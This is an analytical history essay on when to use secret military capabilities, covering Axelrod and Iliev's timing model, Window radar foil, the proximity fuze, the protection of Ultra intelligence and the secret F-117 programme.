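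They also apply the model to four cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm relied on four unknown flaws, and fixing any of them could have weakened it, so P was probably low. Its designers took great care to hide what it was doing, and it escaped detection for 17 months, so S was fairly high. Both values favour early use, and the attackers seem to have used the worm as soon as they could.

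In another case, Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too soon. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths, which are used in electronics and cars, and it cut them off. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then began investing in production outside China. China could have kept its hold over the market for years by not using it, and Axelrod and Iliev argue that it should have waited for a more important dispute.

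That judgement looks weaker now, because China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025 and disrupted car factories in several countries. Its power to do this had survived the first use better than Axelrod and Iliev thought. The cases also provide only weak support for the model, because Axelrod and Iliev chose the values of S, P and the stakes after they knew what had happened.

### Objections to the model

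Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, called the model an excellent start but thought it too incomplete to be practical. They mainly objected that Axelrod and Iliev never properly define the stakes. In a tense political environment, officials may treat every situation as high-stakes, and a threshold is then little help because every situation would pass it.

The harm from acting every time depends on how uneven the real stakes are. With the ordinary die and S at 0.4, an owner who always acts gets 5.47 instead of 5.77, a loss of about 5 per cent. With payoffs that run up to 32, the same owner loses about 19 per cent. Officials who can't tell a crisis from a routine problem therefore do the most damage when real crises are rare and very important.

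Paulson and Griffin also objected that the model leaves out what the owner may lose when a rival discovers the capability. They cited the reported American tapping of German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, which harmed relations between the two countries when it became public. They argued that ignoring such losses could encourage governments to use cyberweapons early and often.

In discussing Stuxnet, Axelrod and Iliev said that an estimate of the gain should include the harm of breaking a precedent against industrial sabotage. Their worked examples include no such losses, and adding one can change the answer. Suppose damaged relations reduce the owner's gain from each use in the first example by an average of 3. The six possible payoffs become −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best threshold rises from the third face to the fourth, and the value of the secret drops from 5.77 to about 2.17. The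 equation can include the loss, but the owner has to guess its size.

Their last objection is that Axelrod and Iliev treat the stakes in each period as independent, when they usually depend on the stakes in the period before. A crisis that is serious on Monday will probably still be serious on Tuesday. Axelrod and Iliev accepted that this could matter over very short intervals but left it out.

In Paulson and Griffin's alternative, the owner chooses a date to start using the capability instead of setting a threshold. The owner then collects gains while the capability stays hidden and suffers losses once it is discovered. If the gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the only sensible choices are to start at once or never. If the possible gain rises and falls at random, the best date depends on how large the swings are. In 10,000 simulated runs of ten steps each, with all other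 values the same, the best time to start was usually the last step when the swings were small and one of the first steps when they were large.

The simulation identifies the best date only after the whole run is over, and a real owner has to decide without that hindsight. Its results are more useful for showing how much the best date can vary than for deciding when to act. Paulson and Griffin's model also requires estimates of future gains and losses, which are no easier to make than estimates of the stakes.

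Both models treat the stakes as outside the owner's control, an assumption Axelrod stated explicitly in 1979. In war, an owner can sometimes create a high-stakes occasion itself. The Allies chose the date of the Normandy landings and could plan the operation around what their intelligence would let them see. Using a secret may also change later stakes, since sinking a convoy this month affects how badly the enemy needs the next one. Neither model gives hidden strength any value in deterring a rival, and neither includes an opponent who can adopt the same weapon and use it in return, a possibility that worried the British government for more than a year.

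### Window

Window was the British codename for strips of metal foil that aircraft dropped to confuse radar. A bundle of strips produced a radar echo like an aircraft's. If hundreds of bombers each dropped a bundle every minute, the operators on the ground would see far more echoes than there were aircraft and could not easily tell which were real. German anti-aircraft guns, searchlights and night fighters all depended on radar, so Window threatened most of the night defences at once.

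Window was also easy to copy. In April 1942 the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of Britain's armed forces, agreed that the Royal Air Force (RAF) could use it. Then Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that Window would affect the radar carried by night fighters as well as the radar that aimed guns. If German bombers dropped it over Britain, British fighters might not be able to find them, so the Chiefs withdrew their permission.

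By then so many people in the RAF were gossiping about Window that the authorities decided to spread a rumour that it had failed its trials. A cartoon inspired by it appeared in the *Daily Mirror*. In October 1942 British scientific intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle. Sir Henry Tizard, another senior scientific adviser, thought this settled the argument, because there was no longer a secret to protect. But a meeting in November postponed Window again. The head of Fighter Command was still worried about his night fighters, and the representative of Bomber Command, which had the most to gain, did not press for it.

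British intelligence was right about the Germans. *Düppel considerations*, named after the German codename for the foil, describes a wartime timetable that lists a January 1942 conference on countering the threat. In October 1942 a section of the German air ministry called for immediate action. By January 1943 a test station had suggested using the Doppler effect, the change in a radar echo caused by an object's movement, to tell aircraft from foil. Aircraft move much faster than drifting foil, so their echoes change more.

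According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the Germans had kept their version out of use because they feared it would give the RAF an effective tool against German radar. Each side was therefore holding back a device the other already understood, for fear of prompting the other to use it.

This situation differs from the one in Axelrod and Iliev's model. By the end of 1942, secrecy was doing little to keep Window effective, and waiting gave the Germans more time to prepare. The main danger in using it was that Germany would copy it. How much that mattered depended on which side had more bombers to send, and by 1943 Britain clearly had more. British officials estimated in June that Germany could keep up raids by only 10 to 15 long-range bombers at a time. The RAF was sending several hundred to a single city.

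In April 1943 the Air Ministry finally recommended using Window from 1 May. The Chiefs of Staff delayed it again, until after the Allied invasion of Sicily, because they did not want the Germans to use it there. In the model, high stakes are always a reason to use the secret, but here they were a reason to wait, because an important operation would also have been the worst time for the enemy to start using Window.

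On 15 July, with Allied troops ashore in Sicily, the Chiefs supported using Window. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still feared what German bombers might do to British cities. Churchill said he would take responsibility for the decision, and Morrison agreed. On the night of 24 July, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg carrying Window.

Only 12 of the RAF aircraft sent to Hamburg failed to return. Losses on the previous six heavy raids on the city had averaged 6.1 per cent, which would have meant about 48 aircraft on this raid. The searchlights moved about aimlessly, and British listeners heard confused exchanges between German pilots and their controllers. Over nine nights the RAF made four major attacks on Hamburg, and the bombing killed tens of thousands of people.

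The Germans realised what was happening during a raid on Essen the next night. By the second big attack on Hamburg, they had stopped trying to guide each fighter to a particular bomber. Their controllers instead broadcast a running commentary on where the bombers were heading, and the pilots found them by eye, which Window could not prevent. According to Canada's official history of its air force, fighters without radar also hunted over the burning cities, where crews could see the bombers against the light below. Over Berlin at the end of August, German aircraft dropped flares from above to help them.

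The table compares losses before and after Window. The figures for June and for Berlin come from the Government of Canada's history.

| Operations in 1943 | Bombers that failed to return |
|---|---|
| Major raids in the Ruhr campaign, March to July | 4.7% |
| Major raids in June alone | 5.4% |
| Hamburg, 24 July (first use of Window) | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 3.5% |
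| Hamburg, 2 August | 4.0% |
| Berlin, 31 August | 7.6% |
| Berlin, 3 September | 6.3% |
| All major raids on Germany, 24 July to mid-November | 4.1% |

Other factors also affected these figures. The RAF flew the fourth Hamburg raid through violent thunderstorms, and Berlin was a much longer flight than the Ruhr, which gave German fighters more time to attack. Losses had also been rising before Window arrived, so they might have been even higher in the later raids without it. Still, the four Hamburg raids show that the advantage shrank within days. Window continued to hamper German radar, but the Germans became steadily better at managing without radar. Axelrod and Iliev's model doesn't capture this gradual decline, because it assumes that a capability either survives or stops working.

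Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, calculated that Window could have saved 230 British bombers and their crews between 1 April and the middle of July 1943, while German imitation of it might have saved 16 German bombers. On those figures, delaying Window made sense only if shooting down one more German bomber mattered more to Britain than saving fourteen of its own. The Chiefs of Staff put the number of British bombers that could have been saved at 286, a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength, and most of these carried seven men.

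Both estimates need some caution because they were made before anyone had dropped Window over Germany and appear to be based on a prediction. In April, a Bomber Command scientist had predicted that Window might save one in three of the aircraft being lost to enemy action. The Chiefs' figure is exactly a third of the 858 British bombers reported lost in that period, and Portal's is about a third of a slightly different total.

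The loss rates after July allow a rough check. In the months after Window came into use, losses averaged 4.1 per cent. At that rate, about 110 more bombers would have returned from the Ruhr campaign. That figure may be too low, because German defences were improving and the targets after July were often deeper inside Germany. At the Hamburg average of 2.8 per cent, about 350 more would have returned, but the Hamburg rate did not last. A saving of between 100 and 300 aircraft in the spring and early summer of 1943 seems reasonable.

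Secrecy did not cause all of those losses. In April 1943 the factories were making too little foil and cutting it to the wrong size, and an automatic launcher was still eighteen months away. Even with permission, Bomber Command could not have started using foil on a large scale that week. But nobody had much reason to speed up production of something the RAF was not allowed to use.

The decision is easier to defend for the spring of 1942, when Britain's bomber force was smaller and memories of the German raids of 1940 and 1941 were fresh. It became harder to defend each month as Germany's bomber force weakened and Britain's grew, but officials still acted as if the danger of 1940 remained. When the Germans began using their own foil, they achieved little against Britain or in the Mediterranean.

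### The proximity fuze

The Allies found a more flexible way to use another device that the enemy could copy. The proximity fuze was a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell. It sent out radio waves and exploded the shell when it detected their reflection from a nearby target, so gunners no longer had to score a direct hit or guess the timing in advance. The Allies feared that the Germans would recover an unexploded shell, copy the fuze, and use it against Allied bombers.

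The US Navy began using the fuze in combat in January 1943, against Japanese aircraft over the Pacific, where any shell that failed to explode would sink. In the summer of 1944 gunners in England fired it at German flying bombs, again with little risk that the enemy would find one. Commanders did not let the army use it against ground troops in Europe until December 1944, when the Germans attacked through the Ardennes forest in Belgium and Luxembourg. Shells with the fuze burst above the German soldiers and sent fragments down into positions that would have protected them from an explosion on the ground.

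In the model, the fuze had a high S over water and a much lower one over a battlefield that the enemy might occupy. The Allies could therefore use it for almost two years where the secret was safe, and wait for a larger emergency before using it elsewhere. By December 1944 they were also much less worried about imitation, because Germany had little time left to copy the fuze and mass-produce it. The RAF had no such choice of place with Window, because it needed to drop the strips over Germany, where the enemy would find them.

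## What was given up to protect Ultra

Britain lost bombers and crews because it delayed using Window, and the loss figures allow a rough estimate of how many. What was given up to protect Ultra is harder to measure, because an attack that a commander called off left no wreckage to count, and the records stayed secret for about three decades. After Ultra became public, writers began to look for wartime disasters that the need to protect it might explain.

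A disaster counts as a sacrifice for Ultra only if the decrypts gave a warning in time, someone who could act understood it, and that person held back to protect the source. The most famous story, that Churchill sacrificed Coventry, is false, because no decrypt clearly warned him that Coventry was the target. Two others, about Crete and the supply ships of the German battleship *Bismarck*, remain in dispute. The evidence is better for two decisions in 1943, when American commanders weighed the danger to the secret and attacked anyway.

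### Coventry, November 1940

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers attacked Coventry, an industrial city in central England, killing 507 civilians and seriously injuring 420 (International Churchill Society, 2012). As the story is usually told, Churchill was warned of the raid but chose not to defend the city, because doing so would have shown the Germans that Britain was reading Enigma. *Myth* (McIver, 2002) traces this story to three books, the first by F.W. Winterbotham, the former RAF officer who had disclosed Ultra. Winterbotham described telephoning Downing Street at three o'clock on the afternoon of the raid with a warning from a decrypt.

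The British knew that a huge raid was coming. By 12 November they had read its codename, Moonlight Sonata, in decrypts. They had also learned of it from a German prisoner, according to an Air Ministry note in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water" October-November 1940*. The prisoner had told his room-mate that every bomber in the Luftwaffe would take part in a colossal raid at the full moon, between the 15th and the 20th, and had named Coventry and Birmingham as the targets.

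Early on 12 November another decrypt pointed to Coventry, Birmingham and Wolverhampton, but it did not mention Moonlight Sonata. Nobody connected the two, according to a separate article by the International Churchill Society that cites Air Ministry files. On the morning before the raid, the ministry still expected the bombers over London. R.V. Jones, a scientist in British air intelligence, received the decrypts at the same time as Winterbotham and said the message Winterbotham described did not exist. He remembered travelling home that evening wondering where the bombers would strike.

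In hindsight, the prisoner's story and the decrypt of 12 November fit together well, and the officials who expected a raid on London were wrong. But they had no need to sacrifice Coventry to protect Ultra. The prisoner had named the city, so his story would have provided a real cover explanation for any extra guns or fighters sent there.

The British had drawn up a counter-plan, codenamed Cold Water, and strengthened Coventry's defences before the raid, according to a detailed study on the website Ghost Bombers. According to the website The Second World War, jamming the radio beams that guided the bombers did not help because the German aircraft carried a new automatic receiver that the British did not know about.

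Bletchley Park was also short of machines. Ghost Bombers quotes an unsigned complaint, written six days after the raid, that the two improved Bombes could not keep up even with the German air force's ciphers and that work on naval messages had stopped. In late 1940 this shortage probably limited Britain's use of Enigma more than any security rule did.

### Crete, May 1941

In May 1941 some 22,000 Germans invaded Crete from the air. General Bernard Freyberg of New Zealand commanded the island's defenders, about 42,000 Allied troops. *The Battle of Crete 1941: The Poverty of Ultra* identifies the airfield at Maleme as decisive. After the first paratroops landed on 20 May, New Zealand troops withdrew from a hill near the airfield because of a misunderstanding, and the Germans flew in reinforcements over the next two days. By 1 June the Allies had lost the island.

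Freyberg had received an unusually full warning. On 13 May a summary of decrypts reached his headquarters, disguised as an agent's report. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, the summary listed Maleme among three places that paratroops would seize on the first day. German fighters and bombers would then move to the island's airfields, and more troops would arrive by air. The summary also mentioned transport by sea.

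In a 1991 letter to The Spectator, *The truth about Crete*, Freyberg's son argued that secrecy had prevented his father from using such warnings. He wrote that his father learned on 11 May that the whole first assault would come by air, with no seaborne force until three days later, but that General Wavell, the commander-in-chief in the Middle East, did not let him act on this. On this view, Wavell was following the rule that nobody should act on Ultra alone. If Freyberg had moved troops to Maleme without another source to explain it, the Germans might have realised that he knew their plan.

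The letter was a reply to the historian Antony Beevor, who had argued in his book *Crete* that Freyberg misread the intelligence. Other evidence suggests that the commanders on Crete worried too much about the sea. Before Freyberg took command, British intelligence had expected simultaneous attacks by air and sea. Weapons and Warfare describes how the summary's references to sea transport confused Freyberg. During the battle, Brigadier Edward Puttick, leading the New Zealand Division, hesitated to commit his reserves. NZHistory's *The Controversies* attributes this mainly to the threat he saw from the sea and partly to fear of more paratroops.

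According to New Zealand Geographic's *Operation Mercury*, Freyberg's defenders argue that he knew the airfields mattered most and the beaches second, but feared that his forces could not withstand an attack on both.

Wavell may have forbidden Freyberg to act on Ultra, and Freyberg may also have misread the threat. The order would have mattered only if Freyberg had wanted to move troops to Maleme, and he would not have wanted to if he expected a serious landing from the sea. The order also cannot explain what happened after 20 May. Once paratroops were landing at Maleme, the Germans had revealed their plan, and a counter-attack there would not have exposed Ultra. The detailed regulations that USCIB reproduced date from 1944, so they cannot establish what Wavell told Freyberg in 1941.

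Secrecy may have done more harm by making the intelligence harder to interpret. Accounts differ on how much Freyberg knew about its source. In one, Wavell told him about Ultra on 30 April. In New Zealand Geographic's, field commanders learned only that the reports were absolutely reliable, while rumours of highly placed spies concealed the real source. In either case he worked from a summary, which made it harder to judge whether the sea transport was meant for a second invasion or only for supplies and reinforcements. An officer in the Mediterranean later warned, in a report quoted by USCIB, that Ultra could mislead an inexperienced reader as often as it enlightened him.

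### The *Bismarck*'s supply ships, June 1941

The Royal Navy sank the *Bismarck* in the Atlantic on 27 May 1941. The tankers and supply ships that Germany had sent to support the battleship on a long raiding cruise were still at sea. *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008) shows that papers captured from German vessels helped the British to solve the main German naval cipher from 1 June. Within weeks the Royal Navy had sunk or captured most of the supply ships.

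In an often repeated account, the Admiralty, which directed the Royal Navy, worried that the Germans would suspect their cipher if they lost every ship so quickly. It therefore decided to spare two, usually named as the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, but British warships whose crews didn't know about the decision came across both by chance.

The evidence for this plan is thin. In *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977), Patrick Beesly, who had been deputy head of the Admiralty's U-boat tracking room, said that decrypted instructions to U-boats had led the navy to seven tankers and supply ships. He did not mention sparing any, but he may have left out the plan because he was giving only a short overview. A British interrogation report reproduced by U-boat Archive also lists seven ships, including the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*. An online timeline by Vogels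 credits Ultra with the sighting of the *Gonzenheim* on 4 June, which would contradict the story of a chance meeting, but the timeline is a weak source.

British warships could plausibly have met the German supply ships by chance, because the hunt for the *Bismarck* had brought many of them into the Atlantic. On 1 June three cruisers were already searching for supply ships. The hunt also gave the Admiralty a good public explanation for finding them. On 6 June it announced that the forces that sank the battleship had "encountered" three supply ships and an armed trawler, and a New Zealand newspaper printed the announcement (*Bismarck's Supply Vessels*, Papers Past).

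Even if the Admiralty did plan to spare the *Gonzenheim* and the *Gedania*, it gave up nothing. The *Gonzenheim*'s crew scuttled their ship as British warships approached, and a British vessel captured the *Gedania* the same day. If the story is true, it shows that holding back was difficult in practice, because the Admiralty could choose not to send anyone after a particular ship but could hardly order its captains to let an enemy tanker go without making them wonder why.

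### Admiral Yamamoto, April 1943

On 14 April 1943, American listening stations picked up a Japanese naval message that contained the travel plans of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. Codebreakers found that on 18 April he would fly from Rabaul to an airfield near the island of Bougainville. He and his staff would travel in two bombers, escorted by six fighters (Cox, 2018, *Operation Vengeance*).

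Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, discussed the message with his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton. One worry was that Japan might replace Yamamoto with someone better. Layton, who had known Yamamoto, said no other Japanese admiral had his stature or originality, and his death would badly damage the Japanese navy's morale.

The other worry was that the Japanese might change their code if they realised that the Americans had ambushed Yamamoto. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Americans were just beginning to use decrypts to steer submarines towards Japanese ships, and the number of sinkings was rising. Admiral William Halsey, whose forces would carry out the attack, shared this concern. Nimitz accepted responsibility for the risk and asked Halsey to make the operation "appear fortuitous", as HistoryNet recounts.

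Layton believed that Nimitz made the decision alone. Navy Secretary Frank Knox may have taken part, but no message from him has been found. Some say President Roosevelt gave the order, but Station HYPO's *Admiral Yamomoto Shoot Down Memo from ADM Wenger* (2026) notes that there is no official record of it.

Sixteen American fighters flew about 600 miles from Guadalcanal by an indirect route and met Yamamoto's aircraft as planned. They shot down both bombers, killing him, and lost one fighter. Nimitz and Layton had prepared a cover story that Australian coastwatchers, who observed the Japanese from hiding places near Rabaul, had reported the flight. The pilots heard this story but soon guessed the truth, and some of them talked. The navy was so angry that it reduced the mission leader's proposed award from a Medal of Honor to a Navy Cross.

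Despite the pilots' talk, the Americans went on reading Japanese naval messages for the rest of the war. They were fortunate that the Japanese had another possible explanation for how the itinerary got out. Cox describes a Japanese naval staff officer who feared that the enemy could read the army's messages. He had ordered his staff to keep the itinerary off army channels, but someone used them anyway.

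The code's survival does not prove that Nimitz was right to take the risk. To kill one man, he endangered a source that could help sink ships for years. Yamamoto's death hurt Japanese morale, but its effect on the war is much harder to measure than the sinkings the Americans might have missed. In the timing model, such a risk makes sense only if the stakes are exceptionally high, and Nimitz had to rely largely on Layton's judgement that they were.

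### The U-boat tankers, 1943

Germany used large submarines to refuel other U-boats at sea so that those boats could operate longer and farther from home. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, arranged the meetings by radio, so decrypts could reveal where several submarines would gather. But the meetings took place in remote parts of the ocean, where the Germans would find an attack hard to explain.

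The British were cautious about attacking these meetings because their convoys depended so heavily on Ultra for protection. Jürgen Rohwer, a German naval historian, compared how many North Atlantic convoys the U-boats found when the Allies could read U-boat messages and when they could not. The table gives his figures, taken from Beesly and colleagues.

| Period | How quickly the Allies read U-boat messages | Convoys found by U-boats |
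|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | At once | 4% |
| September to December 1941 | After short delays | 18% |
| July to December 1942 | Not at all until December | 34% |
| January 1943 | Often at once | 20% |

U-boats found almost twice as many convoys in late 1942 as in late 1941. Only slightly more U-boats were on the convoy routes, so their number probably does not explain the increase. In January 1943 they found fewer convoys, even though their number had risen from about 24 to 40. German codebreakers were also reading more Allied convoy messages in 1942, so Ultra was not the only cause. Still, judging from these figures, the British could lose a great deal if Germany changed its cipher.

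The Americans were more willing to risk exposing Ultra. Captain Kenneth Knowles, who ran the US Navy's submarine tracking room, had visited his British counterpart, Rodger Winn, in 1942 and seen how sparingly the British used it, according to another article from HistoryNet. In March 1943 the Allies divided the Atlantic, with the British and Canadians taking the northern convoy routes and the Americans taking the waters farther south.

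Knowles said that the US Navy never attacked on Ultra without also having a sighting or a direction-finding report. In one operation in the western South Atlantic, decrypts had revealed a meeting between a tanker and a group of U-boats that had been sinking many ships in the area. The Americans had only a doubtful aircraft sighting and an incomplete direction-finding fix to explain how they knew, but they attacked, and Knowles recalled that they sank the tanker and two other U-boats. Winn sent him the dry message "Too true to be good" afterwards.

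Knowles thought the results justified the risk, and he believed the British had more to lose. He also had a reason to use Ultra quickly rather than save it, since it might soon become less useful. Germany was developing faster submarines and a radio system that could send a whole message in about ten seconds. Such short signals would have defeated direction-finding and made messages harder to intercept.

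A German commander who escaped the attack questioned whether U-boat communications were secure, but his superiors still trusted them and kept using the cipher. Beesly said that by the end of 1943 and throughout 1944, the Allies could usually read U-boat messages with little or no delay.

The attacks on the tankers owed less to Ultra than many histories suggest. Chris Intel Corner's *WWII Myths* (2012) quotes the historian Clay Blair, who found that in the summer of 1943 the Allies sank nine of the twelve U-boat tankers then in service, and that decrypts had helped with only two of the nine. Blair based this on the US Navy Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1952). Aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay or flying from small American carriers sank most of the other seven. Dönitz had made the U-boats easier targets by ordering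 them to stay on the surface and fight when aircraft attacked.

Beesly's account of the codebreaking supports the lower figure. In July 1943 the Allies fell three weeks behind in reading U-boat messages, so they often could not have known about a meeting in time. The lower figure may also help explain why the secret survived, since the few losses caused by decrypts would not have stood out among the tankers the Germans were losing in ordinary ways.

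### What the rules cost

USCIB concluded that the rules in force in "the latter part of the War" allowed the greatest possible use of Ultra. Its conclusion therefore does not cover Coventry, Crete or the *Bismarck*'s supply ships, which came earlier.

USCIB also had an interest in finding that strict rules had done little harm during the war. Its security committee wrote the review during a debate about whether to share signals intelligence with foreign officers serving in NATO commands, and such a finding would support keeping the rules. Much of the evidence came from Ultra officers whose job was to enforce the rules, and who naturally reported more about attacks that had taken place than about those that had not.

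Some of the officers quoted in the review were less satisfied. XXIV Corps, an American formation in the Pacific, had direct access to Ultra while it fought independently. Its Ultra officer predicted that army corps would oppose any policy that made them rely on a vaguer version rewritten as orders. In Italy, the US Fifth Army's head of operations had no access to Ultra, although he planned what the army would do.

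Commanders gave up less when they delayed or altered an attack than when they cancelled it. The reconnaissance flight at Marburg and the extra bombing around the ammunition factories took American time and effort, but both attacks still happened. A delay mattered most when the target could move, such as a convoy, because it might escape.

Commanders gave up the use of Ultra intelligence entirely only when they cancelled an attack, and these cases are the hardest to find. Some attacks may never have been planned because a commander already knew he had no cover story. Oehlen notes in a statistical study of Enigma's effect on the Atlantic campaign that secret intelligence records usually stay classified for decades, which makes effects like these difficult to study.

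Independent historians' work supports part of USCIB's verdict. Rohwer, who had served in the German navy and had no reason to defend Allied security rules, ranked Ultra first among the causes of the Allied victory over the U-boats in spring 1943. The Allies could hardly have gained so much from Ultra if they had usually been too cautious to use it.

Rohwer also found that decrypts often went unused for reasons other than secrecy. After two convoy battles in September 1943, the British wrote a summary that seemed to show complete knowledge of German plans. Rohwer compared it with the operational records and found that the decrypts had taken five days to arrive, while the Germans had changed their orders after two. A historian who read only the summary might have concluded that the British knew the German plans in time and chose not to act.

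Convoys could also suffer heavy losses when the Allies did act. In October 1941 they used decrypts to send convoy SC.48 around a line of U-boats, but another U-boat, on its way to join the line, found the convoy by chance. U-boats sank nine of the convoy's merchant ships. In the case of convoy PQ.17, naval intelligence correctly judged that the German battleship *Tirpitz* had not left port, but Sir Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, did not accept this and ordered the convoy to scatter. His order, which was not meant to protect Ultra, had disastrous results.

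The available evidence suggests that in the last two years of the war, the rules for protecting Ultra mainly caused delays, extra work and some loss of precision, and led the Allies to cancel an unknown number of attacks. None of the cases examined here shows that the Allies knowingly accepted a major disaster to protect the secret. The evidence for the earlier years is weaker, and Crete is the most serious possible exception.

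Secrecy could also do harm without anyone deciding to hold back, because people who did not know the reason for an order had less cause to follow it closely. Knowles described a tanker convoy carrying aviation fuel from Trinidad to the Mediterranean. The Allies had routed it south of the Azores to avoid U-boats, but the escort commander went north to find calmer water for refuelling. By the time Knowles's staff learned of the change, it was too late to warn the commander. As Knowles remembered it, only two of the tankers reached port. He did not say whether the commander knew why his assigned route ran south.

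## The F-117: five years in secret service, none in combat

The F-117, unlike Ultra, was not used in battle while it was secret. No secret attacks from the 1980s have come to light, although people sometimes assume that the aircraft flew them. Its pilots trained at night, stood ready for war and went home at weekends. They first bombed an enemy in December 1989, thirteen months after the Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft.

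Even a unit that only trains is hard to hide. It needs a runway, hangars and a large staff, its aircraft fly most nights, and the families of the people who work there will wonder where they go.

### Hiding a working unit

In the autumn of 1980, Major Al Whitley, an instructor at Nellis Air Force Base near Las Vegas, reported as ordered to a room in the visiting officers' quarters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993), a colonel there checked his identity card and asked whether he would postpone staff college and fly A-7s instead. Whitley had to answer before he left the room, without talking to his wife. The offer was puzzling because the Air Force was retiring the A-7, an ageing attack aircraft. He accepted, and months passed before a superior showed him a photograph of a model of the F-117. In October 1982 he became the first pilot in the new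 unit to fly an F-117.

The 4450th Tactical Group told its early recruits they would be testing electronic equipment for the A-7. The cover story worked well because much of it was true. The group did fly A-7s, and its pilots needed them for practice because the cockpit resembled the one planned for the F-117. A new pilot spent about six months flying the A-7 on missions like those he would later fly in the F-117. The Air Force also gave the A-7s an unusual paint scheme, according to The National Interest's *In 1992, America's Super Top Secret Stealth Fighter Fell from the Sky*, and crews built at least one fake equipment pod, nicknamed the "Klingon Cloaking Device". Anyone who suspected the unit was hiding something would probably look for it on the A-7.

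The F-117s were at Tonopah Test Range, a remote airfield 160 miles north of Las Vegas. Lockheed delivered each one at night, inside a large cargo aircraft. In the early years, work often did not begin until an hour after sunset.

Pilots on training flights over California did not try to hide from civilian radar. *When the Classified Crashes…*, an article on an aviation history website that draws on an Air Force accident report, describes one F-117 that flew with its lights on and devices attached to make it show up clearly on radar. Its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to air traffic control, identified it as an A-7, so controllers could follow the aircraft and keep others away from it without learning what it was.

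Every Monday, chartered airliners flew most of Tonopah's 2,500 inhabitants from Nellis to work, and every Friday they flew them back. Many people at Nellis knew what the flights were for but did not talk about them. Whitley's wife knew never to ask where he had been. She found out in November 1988, when they saw a blurred photograph of the F-117 on the evening news, and even then he could only nod.

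Pilots who left the F-117 programme signed what amounted to a promise to forget it. Major Ross Mulhare told his family that he flew F-5 fighters in mock combat, a job he had done some years earlier. After Mulhare died in 1986, his father said that his son had taken a lie-detector test every three months. A colonel quoted by The National Interest recalled that pilots were sometimes not cleared to know how well the aircraft would evade particular enemy defences.

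The F-117 stayed secret much longer than some officials had expected. William Perry, the Pentagon's chief engineer, predicted in 1977 that stealth would become known within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* (2001). The government announced the technology in 1980 but kept the F-117 officially secret for another eight years.

### What it cost to stay hidden

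Mahnken puts the cost of the base at Tonopah at $200 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the cost of all the programme's military construction at $295 million, out of a programme total of $6.56 billion. Only part of the construction cost was due to secrecy, because any new unit needs hangars and housing. But an existing base would probably have been cheaper, and its staff would not have needed to fly to work. In 1990 the airline that carried Tonopah's staff was still making 300 flights a month.

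Guards, vetting and separate computer systems also cost money. Mahnken reports that secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the cost of the B-2, a larger stealth bomber. If the proportion was the same for the F-117, secrecy accounted for roughly $600 million to $850 million of the total. This estimate is uncertain because the B-2 was a much bigger programme. By 1988 the Defense Department had decided it could no longer justify the expense of hiding the F-117 completely when so much about it was already in the press.

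Secrecy also limited pilots' training. In 1990 an F-117 pilot flew 15 to 20 hours a month, slightly less than the average in the Air Force's tactical command. By then the aircraft had been unveiled, and the unit could start flying at sunset and stay up longer. Pilots probably flew less in the secret years, but no published figure confirms it.

The F-117 had only one seat, so every pilot's first flight in it was solo. During the secret years, that flight also took place at night, and the earliest pilots had not practised in a simulator. Colonel Tony Tolin, who later commanded the wing, said a first flight was a lot easier "if you can see outside".

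Other units could hardly practise with an aircraft they did not know existed. By the middle of 1990, nearly seven years after the F-117 became operational, its wing had taken part in one large command exercise and two large combat exercises, all in the previous few months. The habit of secrecy persisted even as war approached, and when F-117s left for the Persian Gulf in 1990, the tanker crews who refuelled them on the first stage did not receive the aircraft's refuelling data. France had similarly kept the mitrailleuse from its own soldiers, although the Air Force did give F-117 pilots years to learn to use their aircraft.

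The isolation had some advantages. Faults in the hydraulics or the flight computer forced Whitley to abandon several attempts at his first take-off, but no reporters or officials were there to ridicule the delays. Lockheed was still improving the design as it built the aircraft, so each differed slightly from the last, and pilots made sure they knew which one they were about to fly. A public programme with so many early problems might have had trouble keeping its funding.

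### The crashes of July 1986 and October 1987

Shortly after one in the morning on Friday 11 July 1986, Ross Mulhare took off from Tonopah. He had told a colleague that he was tired and "couldn't shake it". About half an hour later his F-117 went into a steep dive and hit a hillside near Bakersfield, California, killing him. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When Secrets Crash* (2001) explains that the Air Force scheduled such late flights so that no one would see the aircraft's unusual shape. Mulhare's flight was the last on that night's schedule, according to The X-Hunters, a website about aircraft wrecks.

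Major Michael Stewart died on Wednesday 14 October 1987, when his F-117 crashed in the Nevada desert about three-quarters of the way through a training flight. He crashed at 8.33 in the evening, so a late hour cannot explain his crash, although it might help to explain Mulhare's. Stewart might still have been tired, since the staff worked at night during the week and went home to their families at weekends.

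After the Air Force acknowledged the aircraft, Aviation Week (1989) summarised the accident reports, writing that spatial disorientation, fatigue from a demanding schedule of night flying, and the development of new tactics "may have contributed" to the two crashes. Air & Space Forces Magazine called disorientation the main cause of both and said the layout of the cockpit instruments had contributed.

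A pilot suffers spatial disorientation when he loses track of which way the aircraft is pointing or turning. If he cannot see the horizon, he may feel that he is flying level when he is in a steady turn, so he has to trust his instruments over his sense of balance. The X-Hunters reports that investigators thought Mulhare became disoriented as he turned away from the lights of Bakersfield towards dark mountains.

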